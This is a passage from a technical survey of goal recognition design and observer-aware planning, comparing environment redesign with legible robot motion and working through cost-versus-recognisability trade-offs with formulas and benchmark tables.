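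Because an extra fact can raise wcd, the observer can't use search methods that assume modifications never raise it. As a shortcut, Keren and colleagues skip any fact that is irrelevant to every candidate goal, such as the location of a key that no goal requires. They tested this on seven domains with budgets of one or two facts. When the actor planned optimally, the average reduction in wcd ranged from 0.09 to 3.91, counting only the instances that the search completed both with and without the shortcut. The computation was demanding, and in the domain with pits and monsters the search finished on 10 per cent of instances without the shortcut and 21 per cent with it.

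The method assumes that the actor is unaware of the observer's aim or indifferent to it. An actor that knew the aim might wonder why the observer had mentioned one cell and not another, and one that wanted privacy could go up anyway. Keren and colleagues leave actors that know the aim to future work.

### When the observer intervenes along the way

Information shaping happens once, before the actor starts. Gall and colleagues introduced active goal recognition design, in which the observer and the actor instead take turns. In their example, a toddler runs towards a playground's sand pit and a dangerous slide, which lie in the same direction. A wall between the two areas would have made her choose early. Without one, her caregiver can step into her path, so that she has to go left or right and reveals where she is heading.

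An observer who acts during the trip has to consider time as well as position. In one of Gall and colleagues' grids, the actor would enter the most informative cell to block before the observer could get there, so the observer should block a later cell. As in most GRD, an intervention must not make any goal that is still possible harder to reach.

Here the modification does depend on the goal, since the caregiver steps in only after seeing which way the child runs. It still tells the caregiver nothing new. If o stands for everything the observer has seen so far, then:

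P(m | g, o) = P(m | o)

Once we know what the caregiver saw, also knowing the child's goal doesn't help us predict what the caregiver does. A neighbour who noticed only the caregiver's movement could still infer something about where the child had been running. The equation fails when the robot pushes its own chair, because the robot knows its goal and the person in the doorway doesn't.

Gall and colleagues' algorithm chooses an intervention by searching a tree in which the observer's moves alternate with the actor's. It picks the best option at each of the observer's turns and averages over the actor's possible moves at each of the actor's turns. Search time grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, which is limited by the length of the best plan for the second-furthest goal. Gall and colleagues consider the algorithm impractical for large domains.

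Averaging is appropriate because the actor doesn't anticipate interventions. An actor that anticipated them and wanted privacy could stay on a shared route until the observer was too far away to block anything useful. The observer would then have to plan for the actor's best reply at each turn, as in a two-player game.

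## How can one redesign serve both aims?

In the corridor room, better grip shortens the robot's trip but hides its goal. Separate lanes remove the conflict. A designer who cares about both aims needs a rule for choosing among redesigns like these. The simplest rule is to protect one aim completely. The designer could also accept a limited loss in that aim, assign a penalty to each hidden step, or list every redesign that no alternative beats.

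Let C(σ) be the expected cost of a trip after the modifications σ, averaged over the goals, and let D(σ) be the expected number of steps before the goal is clear. Lower values are better for both. In the corridor room, C is 10 and D is 0 before any change. Better grip lowers C to 7 but raises D to 5. D counts from the robot's first move, so it leaves out anything the modifications themselves reveal. This omission doesn't matter here, because grip and lanes help equally with either goal.

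### Protecting one aim completely

Goal recognition design usually protects the actor's costs:

minimise D(σ), subject to c*(g, ε_σ) ≤ c*(g, ε⁰) for every goal g

Keren and colleagues (2019) treat this condition as optional. They look for the lowest wcd that the designer's constraints allow, and those constraints may keep the lowest cost of reaching each goal unchanged, limit its increase, or cap the number of modifications. The 2016 model of Wayllace and colleagues is stricter and requires these costs to stay exactly the same. It would forbid better grip because that lowers the cost from 10 to 7.

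The inequality above permits better grip but gives no reason to choose it. D is already 0 in the original room, and Keren and colleagues prefer the shortest sequence among equally good ones, so the designer would change nothing. An actor that wants to improve its own room does better with the roles reversed:

minimise C(σ), subject to D(σ) ≤ D(no change)

This rule selects shorter private routes, which reduce the cost to 6. If the private routes can't change, it selects grip with lanes, at a cost of 7. If the designer can only improve the floor, the rule leaves the room unchanged.

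Neither version requires weighing a step of travel against a step of waiting. The drawback is that the protected aim has absolute priority, so the reversed rule would reject a saving of three steps if it made the observer wait a tenth of a step longer.

### Allowing a limited loss

A less rigid rule lets the actor's costs rise by up to δ above some reference cost:

minimise D(σ), subject to C(σ) ≤ C_ref + δ

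The designer has to choose an acceptable loss, δ, but does not have to put a value on each hidden step. The result depends heavily on the reference cost, C_ref. Suppose the only change the designer can make is to improve the floor. If C_ref is the original cost of 10, leaving the floor alone is always acceptable and keeps D at 0, so the robot never gets better grip. If C_ref is the lowest cost available, which is 7, the designer leaves the floor slippery only when δ is at least 3. With any smaller δ, the robot gets better grip, but the observer waits five steps.

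An average can also hide a loss that falls on only one goal. For example, a barrier across the dock's branch lengthens only the trips to the dock. To protect each kind of trip, a designer has to apply the bound to each goal separately.

In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein apply a bound of this kind to a different pair of aims. A robot pushes a box to its destination and may dirty a rug on the way, because its model of the room contains no information about the rug. A human designer can cover the rug, remove it or block the way to it. If V*(E₀) is the robot's best expected reward in the original room and V*(E′) its best in the modified one, the designer may keep a modification only if:

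V*(E₀) − V*(E′) ≤ δ_A

The robot and the designer take turns. The robot plans for the current room and shows the designer some sample trips. The designer estimates the damage and tries the modification that reduces the damage most after subtracting the cost of making it. The robot then plans again, and the designer undoes the modification if the robot's loss exceeds δ_A.

A simulated robot moved around a room of 15 by 15 cells, slid to the right on one move in ten, and was allowed no loss. From five sample trips, the designer found a modification that avoided the damage. A driving simulation tested bounds of up to 25 per cent of the original optimal value. Allowing the car a larger loss (δ_A) reduced side effects more than making the designer more tolerant of damage. The cost of the car's trips also depended mainly on δ_A.

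The analogy with recognisability is limited because many of the designer's options, such as a protective sheet over the rug, reduce the damage without changing what the robot does. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call these modifications policy-preserving, and they need no slack. But if a modification leaves the best policies for every goal and all the outcome probabilities unchanged, an observer who sees every step gets the same evidence as before. Extra sensors can provide more evidence when the observer can't see every step, but most other ways of making a goal clearer have to change an agent's route.

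Raising the bound on the actor's loss gives the designer more layouts to choose from, so the lowest achievable wcd can only fall or stay the same. The tolerance for detours in the airport hall is also a number of extra steps, but raising it gives the actor more plans to choose from, so the wcd of a particular layout can only rise or stay the same.

### Putting a price on hidden steps

With a weight w for each hidden step and a design cost K(σ), the designer can combine everything in one number:

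minimise J(σ) = C(σ) + w × D(σ) + K(σ)

The weight w is the number of extra steps of travel the designer would accept to let the observer know the goal one step sooner. At w = 0.5, that is half a step. In Keren and colleagues' 2017 Utility Maximizing Design model, −J would be the designer's utility. A weight of 0 gives ER-UMD, and a negative weight suits a robot whose goal should stay private.

In the corridor room, no change gives J = 10 and better grip gives 7 + 5w, if we ignore the cost of the grip itself. Better grip alone is therefore the better choice when w is below 0.6. More generally, if the improved floor has a success probability p above 0.5, the robot saves 8 − 4/p steps and hides its goal for 4/p, so better grip pays when:

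w < (8 − 4/p) / (4/p) = 2p − 1

At p = 0.51 this limit is only 0.02, so a designer who puts almost any weight on how long the observer waits should not improve the floor just enough to attract the robot.

If separate lanes add a design cost of c, improving the floor's grip and adding lanes gives J = 7 + c. This is better than improving the grip alone if c is below 5w, and better than leaving the room unchanged if c is below 3. It is the best of the three options only if both conditions hold.

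| w | c | No change | Grip alone | Grip and lanes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | grip and lanes |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | grip alone |
| 1 | 2.5 | 10 | 12 | 9.5 | grip and lanes |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 11 | no change |

The other terms are averages for one trip, so c must be too. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein note that a designer can spread the effort of a modification over repeated runs of the task. If building the lanes takes as much effort as 100 steps and the robot makes 50 trips, c is 2. If it makes only 20 trips, c is 5 and the lanes aren't worth building at any weight.

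Using a single weight also assumes that every hidden step does the same harm, which is a poor assumption for the observer who needs three steps' notice to clear a box from the dock. Cutting the wait in the corridor from five steps to four would not help, because it would still leave only one step's notice. A penalty for trips that give less than three steps' notice would better match this observer's needs.

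### Listing the designs that nothing beats

A designer who can't settle on a weight or a limit can list the Pareto-optimal designs. A design σ is Pareto-optimal if no allowed design σ′ has

C(σ′) ≤ C(σ) and D(σ′) ≤ D(σ), with at least one of the two strictly lower

This only requires people to agree that shorter trips and shorter waits are better. Someone still has to choose from the list, but they can see exactly what they would give up with each choice.

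The list may be short. If the designer can only improve the floor, to any p between 0.4 and 0.8, only two outcomes remain, (10, 0) and (7, 5), because every floor with p strictly between 0.5 and 0.8 is worse than p = 0.8 on both counts. If lanes are also available, grip with lanes achieves (7, 0) and beats both. If the designer can also shorten the private routes, the list has a single entry, (6, 0). But if design cost counts as a third aim, leaving the room alone always stays on the list because no redesign costs less.

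The list can contain designs that no weight would select. Suppose the builder could leave the corridor slippery and instead open a path on which the trip takes 9 steps and the routes to the two goals share the first 3. Neither (10, 0) nor (7, 5) beats this design, (9, 3), on both counts. Its weighted cost is 9 + 3w, which is below 10 only if w is less than 1/3, and below 7 + 5w only if w is more than 1. No weight satisfies both conditions. A designer who can accept a wait of three steps but not five would still find this design by limiting the wait and choosing the shortest trip within that limit.

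*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024) uses a similar list for another two-party problem, in which a principal has a limited budget for changing an agent's rewards. For deterministic problems with a fixed horizon, its algorithm works with a frontier of vectors, each containing the principal's utility and the agent's. The algorithm is exact if all rewards are multiples of a small number ε. Otherwise it is approximate, and greater precision takes more time. Unlike recognisability, however, both utilities in that problem come from reward functions.

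### Why the joint problem is harder

ER-UMD is manageable partly because the actor's utility is the sum of rewards for its own steps. It would be convenient to treat recognisability the same way, by giving the robot a small penalty for each ambiguous step and letting an ordinary planner do the rest.

But whether a step is ambiguous depends on what a robot with a different goal would do. On the gripped floor, a robot's first step into the corridor reveals nothing if both private routes take 10 steps. If the dock's private route takes 6, the same step shows that the robot is going to the window. Nothing about the step itself has changed, so no fixed penalty for it could be right in both rooms. The objective has to compare the best policies for all the goals:

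minimise C(σ) + w × D( Π*(g₁, ε_σ), …, Π*(gₙ, ε_σ) ) + K(σ)

A designer could compute these policies for every layout and then write the right penalties into each one. That would require solving an MDP for every goal in every layout, which the search is supposed to avoid. The penalties would also change the robot's routes, and so change what its steps reveal about its goal.

The ER-UMD search also loses its guarantee once the objective includes recognisability because, as Keren and colleagues warn, simplifying the room can change which policies are optimal. The corridor room shows how the estimates can then cause the search to miss an improvement. Suppose the room has its original slippery floor, w = 2, and the only available modification shortens both private routes from 10 steps to 8, at no design cost. In the real room, the robot would stay on its private route, so J would fall from 10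 to 8. In the simplified room, no move ever fails, so the corridor trip takes only 6 steps and the robot's goal stays hidden for 4 of them, giving an estimate of 6 + 2 × 4 = 14. Because this is higher than the exact value of 10 for the unmodified room, the search stops and leaves the room unchanged.

One can restore the guarantee by using the simplified room only to estimate the trip's cost and assuming that the wait is 0. The estimate is then 6, so the search examines the modification and finds its true value of 8. This is always safe because the real cost and wait can't be lower than these figures. But such an estimate doesn't help the search tell recognisable layouts from ambiguous ones.

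The shortcuts from goal recognition design don't transfer either. They speed up the search by ignoring many modifications, but Keren and colleagues point out that they assume the designer can only remove actions. Removing an action that no optimal plan uses leaves the optimal plans unchanged, but improving it can create a new optimal plan, as the corridor shows.

Searching one modification at a time can also miss useful combinations. At w = 1, better grip alone raises J from 10 to 12, and lanes alone have no effect because nobody uses the slippery corridor. A search that accepts only immediate improvements would make neither change, although together they lower J to 7 plus their design cost.

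One remedy is to offer each such combination as a unit. Au (2024), in *Block-Level Goal Recognition Design*, groups related modifications into blocks that each replace a whole region of the environment. In his example, an actor can take any of four paths to two goals, and the designer must put one of three sets of walls into the same region. Two of the sets give a wcd of 6 and the third gives 3, but the walls in a set are useful only if all of them are present. Blocks can contain smaller blocks, so a designer can settle the overall layout before its details. Au found that this made the search much faster. His method assumes that actions never fail and requires every goal to stay reachable, but it does not count the added length of trips. A block that combined grip with lanes would still be a natural extension.

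### A search that works with any measure

*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, by Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, separates the search from the measure it optimises. Its method, GER (General Environment Redesign), first uses a planner to build a library of the actor's good plans for each goal. It then tries removing one action, then two, and so on, evaluating the chosen measure each time, and keeps the best redesigns found before time runs out. If two redesigns have the same value and the same number of removals, GER keeps both.

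For measures of transparency and privacy, GER shrinks the search by testing the removal of only those actions that appear in the library. It can also calculate wcd quickly by comparing the beginnings of stored plans, whereas the older method of Keren and colleagues must generate and solve new planning problems for each redesign.

Pozanco and colleagues tested GER on 300 environments with three to five goals each, a 15-minute limit, and actors that always plan optimally. They built these environments because they could not obtain the ones from the earlier work. The table compares the two methods on the problems where both lowered wcd.

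| Domain | Time with GER | Time with older method | wcd before | wcd after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 1.0 s | 63.7 s | 5.2 | 3.7 with both |
| Depots | 1.0 s | 69.0 s | 5.0 | 4.0 with both |
| Grid | 8.1 s | 345.0 s | 4.2 | 1.8 with GER, 2.2 with older method |
| Competition grid | 1.1 s | 119.9 s | 11.1 | 8.5 with both |

The speed-up is large, but GER improved the transparency and privacy measures on only about 16 per cent of the problems. Some of the remaining environments may have had no better design, and in others GER ran out of time. In grids with many optimal plans, it could spend the whole 15 minutes building the library. The experiments also capped the library at 1,000 plans, although GER's guarantee of an optimal redesign requires a complete one. A robot that has to go seven cells up and seven across an open floor has 3,432 shortest routes, more than the cap allows.

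GER also includes measures for actors that want privacy. A high wcd does not guarantee privacy, because wcd is only the longest time a goal might stay hidden. Suppose a robot in a five-by-five grid like the airport hall starts in the middle of the bottom row, and its possible goals are the two top corners. The wcd is 4, but a robot that turns on its first step reveals its goal immediately. Pozanco and colleagues therefore define worst-case non-distinctiveness (wcnd), the number of steps the goal is guaranteed to stay hidden whichever optimal plan the actor follows. In the original grid, wcnd is 0. Removing four actions forces the robot to go straight up four times before it turns, which raises wcnd to 4 without making either trip longer.

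A similar measure for plans, wcpnd, is the number of steps for which an observer can't tell which plan the actor is following, even if the observer knows the goal. In the Blocks problems that GER could improve, it raised the average wcnd from 2.4 to 4.4. In Logistics, GER never lowered wcd, but it raised wcnd from 0 to 10 in the problems it improved. Hiding a goal and revealing it can therefore differ greatly in difficulty within the same domain.

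The other four measures concern how close the actor comes to certain places on its way, and could be used, for example, to keep people away from danger during an evacuation. None of the eight measures includes the actor's costs, and a redesign is valid as long as every goal stays reachable. Suppose the corridor floor were perfect, so that a trip through it took 6 steps. Removing either the move into the corridor or the move from the fork towards the dock would reduce wcd to 0. Each change takes one removal, so the two are equally good under GER's definition of an optimal redesign. But the average trip would take 10 steps after the first change and 8 after the second.

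A designer could correct this by giving GER a measure that combines wcd with plan cost. This still wouldn't serve both aims, because GER only removes actions and so can't shorten a trip. If GER could also add actions, it would need plans from outside its library, which contains only those possible in the original environment.

### Learning which layouts reveal the goal

Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents Using Machine Learning*, train a neural network to predict wcd so that the search no longer has to calculate it for each layout. The paper first appeared in 2024 as *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, and the details below come from that version, which also reports tests of the method with people.

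The designer starts with a model of how actors behave. The model may be an optimal planner, a simulation of a person who discounts the future too steeply, or a network trained on records of human moves. A program generates random layouts, works out what the modelled actor would do for each goal, and counts how many initial actions are the same across goals. For each type of actor, a predictor network learns to estimate this count from the layout alone. With 150,000 layouts of 13 by 13 cells, the predictor's mean squared error was about 0.18, or a typical error of about 0.4 steps.

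The search then minimises:

L = wcd(ε′, h) + Σ λᵢ × (cᵢ(ε, ε′) − Bᵢ)

Here ε is the original environment, ε′ the modified one, cᵢ the cost of each type of modification and Bᵢ the budget for it. The multiplier λᵢ sets the penalty for exceeding that budget. Because the network is differentiable, the program can calculate which small change to the layout would lower L fastest. Cells are either blocked or open, so the program changes the cell with the strongest gradient, skips it if the change is invalid, and repeats until it converges. The designer can't set a budget directly and has to try several values of λ instead. Larger values lead to fewer modifications.

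On 200 random grids of 6 by 6 cells, all the methods reduced wcd by similar amounts, but the learned method took 0.2 seconds with the largest budget, compared with about 2 seconds for exhaustive search. On grids of 13 by 13 cells, exhaustive search and the older pruning method could not finish any instance within an hour. The learned method reduced wcd more than greedy searches, which pick the best single change at each step. With large budgets, it was also about three times as fast as the greedy search that used the same network.

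Kasumba and colleagues also let the designer unblock cells, which GER can't do. In another experiment, the designer rearranged a simulated kitchen so that an observer could tell sooner which of two recipes a cook was preparing. The method again did better than greedy search in both settings. Unblocking a cell can shorten a trip as well as reveal a goal, so it could serve both aims, but Kasumba and colleagues report only wcd and computing time. A designer could add the increase in the actor's expected cost to L as another term with its own λ. Each λ would then work like the weight in J, though the network would need further training to predict trip costs.

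The method is not guaranteed to find the best layout. Following gradients can lead to a design that no single change improves, as in the corridor room at w = 1. The search may also favour layouts whose wcd the network underestimates, so a careful designer would calculate the exact wcd of the final layout.

The table compares these methods on the two points that matter most for a robot on a slippery floor.

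| Method | What it optimises | Can actions fail? | How it treats the actor's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER-UMD, by Keren and colleagues | expected utility | yes | minimises them |
| Stochastic goal recognition design, by Wayllace and colleagues | wcd or ecd | yes | keeps them unchanged |
| Deterministic goal recognition design, by Keren and colleagues | wcd | no | can keep them unchanged or limit their rise |
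| Environment shaping, by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein | side effects | yes | limits their rise |
| GER | any measure of the actor's plans | no | ignores them if goals stay reachable |
| Blocks, by Au | wcd | no | ignores them if goals stay reachable |
| Learned prediction, by Kasumba and colleagues | predicted wcd | in the model, but its wcd follows one path per goal | ignores them |

Environment shaping comes closest to a trade-off, but it doesn't measure recognisability. The stochastic methods of Wayllace and colleagues have a suitable measure and a cost constraint, but they don't let the designer reduce the cost of a trip.

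For a small room, a designer can combine these methods by checking every allowed set of modifications. For each set, the designer solves one MDP per goal to find the trip costs and optimal policies, then uses those policies to calculate the wait. With 20 possible modifications, a budget of three and four goals, there are 1,351 sets and 5,404 ordinary MDPs to solve, plus 1,351 augmented ones if all-goals wcd is the measure. The designer can then pick out the Pareto-optimal designs from the full list of costs and waits, or apply any weight or limit to it, without further planning. With 40 possible modifications and a budget of five, however, there are about 760,000 sets, and checking them all soon becomes impractical.

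## Is it cheaper to change the environment or the behaviour?

The methods in the last comparison mostly assume that the actor takes the route requiring the least effort through whatever room the designer provides. A robot can also make its goal clear to the person in the doorway by changing how it moves and leaving the room as it is. This takes extra effort on every trip, whereas the room only has to be redesigned once. Which option takes less effort overall depends on how much extra effort the clearer behaviour requires, the number of trips, and whether the redesign makes each trip longer.

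### Motion that shows where it is going

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two properties that people often treat as one. Legible motion lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently, while predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict when possible goals are close together. A robot hand that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring objects is predictable, but for much of the reach it could be going for either. Swinging out to one side first makes the goal clearer but the motion less predictable.

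Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn legibility into something a robot can optimise. Their model assumes that the observer expects efficient motion, so a detour counts as evidence against a goal. Let C be the cost of the path from the start s to the present position q, and let V_g(x) be the lowest cost of reaching goal g from x. Then:

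P(g | path) ∝ P(g) × exp(−[C + V_g(q) − V_g(s)])

The expression in square brackets is the length of the detour if g is the goal. In the airport hall, a passenger who steps left at once has made no detour if heading for the domestic gates, but a detour of two steps if heading for the international ones. If both destinations were equally likely at first, the probability that the passenger is going to the domestic gates rises to 88 per cent after that step and to 98 per cent after a second step left. It stays at 50 per cent if the passenger walks straight ahead.

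The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal g* over the whole trip, with a weight f(t) that favours early moments:

legibility = Σ f(t) × P(g* | path up to t) / Σ f(t)

The robot looks for the path with the highest score whose total cost stays within a limit L. This caps how much cost the robot can add to each trip to make its goal clear, but Dragan and Srinivasa introduced L to stop the robot from exaggerating its motion indefinitely. It could otherwise do so because the formula assumes that the observer will always choose among the listed goals, however strange the path becomes.

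They tested seven limits on videos of a simulated point moving towards one of two goals. The limits apply to a cost based on squared speed, so they are not numbers of steps. Participants stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal, and 297 gave usable answers. A score that combined speed and accuracy was highest with a limit of 40 and did not improve with higher limits, up to 320. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a trip. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw the path with a limit of 40, and more inclined to think that the point was heading for neither goal.

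Even moderate exaggeration may not achieve much. Another experiment compared ordinary and legible reaching by a simulated point, a two-armed robot and a person. The legible versions scored 6.75 on average and the ordinary ones 5.73, a statistically small effect. But Dragan (2015) reports in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that legible and predictable motion improved performance and made collaboration more fluent in a physical task that people and robots did together.

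### Rewards for revealing or hiding a goal

A robot can also learn to be clear without a model of any particular observer. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, add an information term to the actor's ordinary reward:

maximise E[total reward] + β × I(A; G | S)

The second term is the mutual information between the goal G and the action A, given the state S, so it measures how much the actor's choices in a given state depend on its goal. A positive β rewards the actor for revealing its goal, and a negative β rewards it for hiding the goal. The size of β determines how much ordinary reward the actor will give up to do either.

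In the first test, an agent on a five-by-five grid had to reach one of the two top corners. With a positive β, it learned to show its goal with its first move. With a negative β, it hid its goal by going straight up for as long as it could without lengthening the trip. A second agent, which had to work out the goal by watching the first, took about 30 per cent longer to reach the goal when the first agent hid it than when the first agent revealed it. Neither behaviour lengthened the first agent's trip, because it was only choosing among equally short routes.

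In a second test, the agent needed a key to open one of two doors. It could take the key for its own door, which revealed its goal, or a master key, which hid the goal but lay on a longer route. With a negative β, it learned to take the longer route in about half of the training runs. The second agent, which had a shorter path to the doors, then reached the goal first or at the same time in much less than half of the trials, compared with nearly all of them before. This shows that the method can learn to hide the goal even when that requires a longer route. It does not show how much utility an agent loses by making its goal clear, because the shortest route already revealed the goal.

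Strouse and colleagues also mention Tsitsiklis and Xu (2018), who derived a trade-off between how long an agent takes to reach a secret goal and how well an adversary can predict that goal. The proof relies on restrictive assumptions, such as that all goals are almost equally likely.

The information term is an imperfect measure of how early the observer recognises the goal, because it depends on the actor's present state but not on what the observer has already seen. An actor can therefore be rewarded repeatedly for conveying the same information. The agent on the grid kept signalling its goal with every later move, although its first move had already made the goal clear.

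### Planning around what the observer believes

The observer-aware Markov decision process (OAMDP), which Miura and Zilberstein introduced in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, avoids this repetition by keeping track of the observer's belief. The actor has a model of how the observer draws conclusions, and its reward depends on the belief this model predicts:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ × R(s_t, a_t, b_t) ]

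Here b_t is the probability distribution over goals that the observer is assumed to hold after seeing everything up to time t. To produce legible behaviour, the designer can penalise the distance between b_t and certainty about the true goal. Once the observer is certain of the true goal, the penalty disappears and the actor has no reason to keep signalling. Other rewards produce explicable or deceptive behaviour from the same model.

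In one example, a robot stacks lettered blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS. The most efficient first move is to remove the S, which suits both words. To make it clear that the goal is ARMS, the robot instead starts by putting the R on top of the A, which makes RAMS harder to spell. The robot signals its goal by changing its surroundings, so clear behaviour and redesign of the environment aren't always distinct.

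Miura and Zilberstein also combine legibility with explicability by letting the observer suspect that the agent is acting at random. A robot that makes a large detour to rule out the wrong goal might then seem to be acting at random, so it makes a smaller one. This has much the same effect as the limit on inefficient motion in Dragan and Srinivasa's method.

Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, write the reward as a weighted average of two parts:

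R = λ × R_task(s, a) + (1 − λ) × R_belief(b)

The closer λ is to 0, the more utility the actor will give up to help the observer understand it. The actor can also make its goal clear without taking a longer route by sending messages, though each message reduces its utility. For example, when a robot that sorts rubbish drops an item into the wrong bin, an observer can't tell whether it slipped or misidentified the item, so the robot can announce which bin it is aiming for. Another robot first moves in a direction that rules out some goals, then sends messages to distinguish between the rest.

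The computation is harder than ordinary planning because the reward depends on the history of the trip. Miura and Zilberstein proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the observer reasons by Bayes' rule and the trip has limited length, and no efficient general method is known for PSPACE-complete problems. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) reduces the computation by restricting the observer's belief to points on a regular grid. An ordinary planner is enough in a room where all the most efficient routes already reveal the goal, as with the separate lanes.

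*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends the model to observers who see only part of what happens. The objective is still a sum of rewards that depend on the observer's belief, but that belief now comes from the observer's observations, which the actor knows and can plan around.

Their experiments give some idea of how much legible behaviour adds to the task cost. In a maze with three possible goals, the observer could see only one row of cells. An actor heading for the goal on the left went to the leftmost visible cell and returned to it several times before going on to the goal. The table compares its average task cost with that of an actor that ignored the observer. Each move added 0.01 to the task cost, with later moves weighted slightly less.

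| Task | Ignoring the observer | Legible behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with one visible row, left goal | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Maze with one visible row, middle goal | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Maze where the observer notices the actor half the time | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The legible trips cost about 15, 64 and 25 per cent more, although rounding makes these percentages rough. The actor accepted this because the objective put little weight on moves. When the observer considered all three goals equally likely, the uncertainty penalty for one step was more than 80 times the cost of a move. In a building where the robot makes this trip every day, adding a sensor near the goals might be cheaper than having the robot walk back and forth in the one visible row.

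### Paying for a redesign over many tasks

Kulkarni and colleagues compared a one-off design cost with costs that recur on every task. They measured explicability, not how soon the observer can infer an unknown goal, and used deterministic tasks, so their results bear on goal recognisability only by analogy.

The observer's mental model of the robot may be wrong about what the robot can do. The inexplicability score of a plan is its distance from the nearest plan the observer would expect. In the experiments, every action costs 1, and a plan that is k steps longer than expected scores eᵏ. A plan of the expected length scores 1, the lowest possible value. If the observer believes the plan is impossible, the score is infinite.

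The designer tries to keep three quantities low: the observer's total surprise, the cost of the modifications and the cost of the robot's plans. The search combines them in a weighted sum. For T tasks, this is:

minimise w_S × S × (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + w_D × K + w_P × T × C

S is the average inexplicability score of the most explicable plan for each task, K the cost of the modifications, and C the average cost of those plans. The three weights are w_S, w_D and w_P. The discount γ represents an observer who gradually gets used to the robot. With γ = 0.9, surprise counts in full the first time, at 0.9 of its full value the second time and at 0.81 the third. K has no factor of T because the designer modifies the environment only once.

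The program searches through sets of modifications. For each set, it finds the most explicable plan for every task by solving a planning problem that combines the robot's model with the observer's. An action is possible in this problem only if both models allow it.

### The robot waiter

Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate the objective with a restaurant where a robot carries food from the kitchen to two booths. The customers expect it to pass between two tables, but it can't, so it goes round them. Nothing the robot can do would match their expectation. The designer can place barriers across any of six passages that the tables already close to the robot. The robot's route stays the same, but customers can now see that the shorter way is closed, so they come to expect the longer one.

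The weights were 1 for inexplicability, 30 for design and 0.25 for plan cost, with γ = 0.9. The program installed no barriers when the robot had to serve a new customer once, whether there was one possible booth or two. It installed them when the robot could serve the same customers up to ten times.

As a simplified example, suppose the robot's route is four steps longer than the customers expect, and two barriers, each with a design cost of 1, would make the route fully expected. The barriers lower the inexplicability score from e⁴ (about 55) to 1, a saving of 54. Their weighted cost is 2 × 30 = 60, so they aren't worth installing for one visit. Over ten visits, the discounted saving is 6.5 times as large, or about 350.

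### What redesign cost in the benchmarks

The same study tested the method on three standard planning domains, with 20 design problems in each and three equally likely tasks per problem. The weight on inexplicability was 1, and the other two weights were 0.25. In every domain, the observer overestimated the robot's abilities. The table shows the average changes after redesign.

| Domain | What the observer wrongly believes | Inexplicability, one task | Plan cost, one task | Inexplicability, ten tasks | Plan cost per task, ten tasks |
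|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | the robot can hold several blocks at once | −84.5% | +9.6% | −84.5% | +9.6% |
| IPC-Grid | the robot can move diagonally | −59.3% | none | −59.3% | none |
| Driverlog | loading a truck doesn't depend on where the driver is | −29.1% | +8.5% | −39.3% | +14.8% |

IPC-Grid was the only domain where redesign placed no burden on the robot. The modifications there removed diagonal moves that were in the observer's model but that the robot could never make. In practice, the designer might simply tell the observer that the robot can't move diagonally. In the other two domains, the modifications imposed new rules on the robot. For example, a driver in Driverlog had to get out before anyone could load or unload the truck. This rule made the robot's behaviour easier to anticipate but could add an action to every delivery.

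The 59.3 per cent reduction in IPC-Grid may be a poor guide to the effect on a typical task, because a few long plans can dominate the average. The score grows exponentially with the number of extra steps, so a plan ten steps longer than expected scores about 22,000. Before redesign, the average score was 3,572, with a standard deviation of 12,044. The scores in Driverlog were much smaller and fell from 2.26 to 1.60. Since no score can be lower than 1, this was about half of the largest possible reduction.

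In Blocksworld and IPC-Grid, the search also used its full 30 minutes, so a better redesign may exist.

The benchmarks test the trade-off between clear behaviour and plan cost less than the objective suggests. Every action has a cost of 1, so the most explicable plan is the shortest one that both the robot's and the observer's models allow. An observer who overestimates the robot should consider all of its real plans possible, so the robot's shortest plan should qualify. Before the redesign, the robot could therefore probably be as explicable as possible without taking any extra actions. The benchmarks mainly compared redesigning the environment with leaving the observer surprised.

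### Why fifty tasks led to no redesign

A redesign can become less attractive as the robot repeats its tasks more often. Kulkarni and colleagues found this in one Driverlog problem, where they allowed at most two modifications and varied the number of tasks and the weight on inexplicability. The program chose modifications for a single task, but for 50 tasks it chose none at any of the four weights they tried.

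As the number of tasks grows, the observer's total surprise levels off but the robot's extra plan cost keeps rising. With γ = 0.9, total surprise over T tasks is the single-task score multiplied by (1 − 0.9ᵀ)/0.1. This factor is 1 for one task, 6.5 for ten and 9.95 for 50, and it stays below 10. The extra plan cost is 50 times as high for 50 tasks as for one.

The average figures from the Driverlog benchmark show how this works. The redesign chosen for one task lowered the inexplicability score by 0.66 and added 0.71 to the plan cost, which counts as 0.18 after weighting. The modifications themselves had a weighted cost of 0.20. If the designer kept this redesign for longer periods, the totals would be:

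| Number of tasks | Surprise avoided | Design and extra plan cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 6.6 | 9.1 | −2.5 |

The redesign stops being worthwhile after about 35 tasks. Unlike the restaurant barriers, it has a recurring cost as well as an initial one. If barriers leave the robot's route unchanged, more visits can only strengthen the case for building them. But the observer also grows more tolerant, so if the barriers' weighted cost is more than ten times the surprise they prevent on the first visit, they will never be worth building for the same customers.

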